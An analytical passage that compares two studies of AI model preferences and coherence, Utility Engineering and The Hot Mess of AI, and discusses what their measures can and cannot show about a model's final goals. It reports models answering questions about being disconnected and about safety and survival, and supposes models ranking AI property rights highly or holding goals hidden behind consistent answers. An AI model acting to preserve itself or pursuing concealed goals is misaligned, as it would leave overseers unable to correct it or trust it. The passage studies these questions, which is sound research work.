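Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training it to match the views of a citizen assembly. This reduced its political biases, including in situations that weren't part of the training. If capability had fixed those preferences, the training should have failed or made the model less capable. The result suggests that the political preferences of present models depend a good deal on how people train them, but one successful case with a model of that size isn't enough to predict how a superintelligence would respond.

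In the models studied in *Utility Engineering*, capability and exposure to human writing grew together, so we can't tell which one explains their similar preferences. A better test would train equally capable models on very different writing. If they still came to prefer the same things, shared text would be a much less convincing explanation.

### How both results can be right

The two teams measured different things, so their results don't conflict, even though one seems to show smarter models becoming more consistent and the other less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices between events form a ranking, and those choices had no correct answer. Hägele and colleagues started from a correct or intended answer and examined what kind of mistakes a model makes when it misses that answer. A mathematician with steady preferences, for example, can still get a different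 wrong answer each time they attempt a long calculation.

The answers also differ in length. In *Utility Engineering* a model replied with a single letter, while in *The Hot Mess of AI* it often reasoned at length first. If scatter increases with the amount of reasoning, we should expect the least scatter in one-letter answers.

One part of the second study comes close to testing preferences after reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical. However, across the questions about safety and survival, longer reasoning generally went with more varied answers. Repeating the forced choices, but letting the models reason for several pages first, might produce less neat rankings.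 The models might also correct themselves, as they seemed to do with larger reasoning budgets.

Neither study shows what a model's final goals are. Suppose a model ranks "AIs gain the legal right to own property" very high. It might value this as a final goal, expect it to lead to something else, or merely predict that an AI in a story would say so. The model would answer with the same letter in all three cases. Error-incoherence reveals even less about final goals, because it measures distance from a target that the researchers chose. A model that reliably aims at some other target can have the same bias as one that is reliably confused.

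The test agents make the gap easier to see. The paperclip maximiser would rank the 500 events by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the staple maximiser would do the same with staples. If they answered honestly, both would look at least as consistent as the best language models. The agent that wants to cease existing would rank its own end first and might be indifferent to everything else, which would lower its score on the study's measure of decisiveness. The agent that ignores future Tuesdays would look normal unless some of the events had dates.

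Even the agent with circular preferences over tea, coffee and cocoa would probably pass, although a trader could still take its money by selling it those drinks. If the three drinks were among the 500 events and the agent ranked all the others consistently, only one of the 20,708,500 possible groups of three would be circular.
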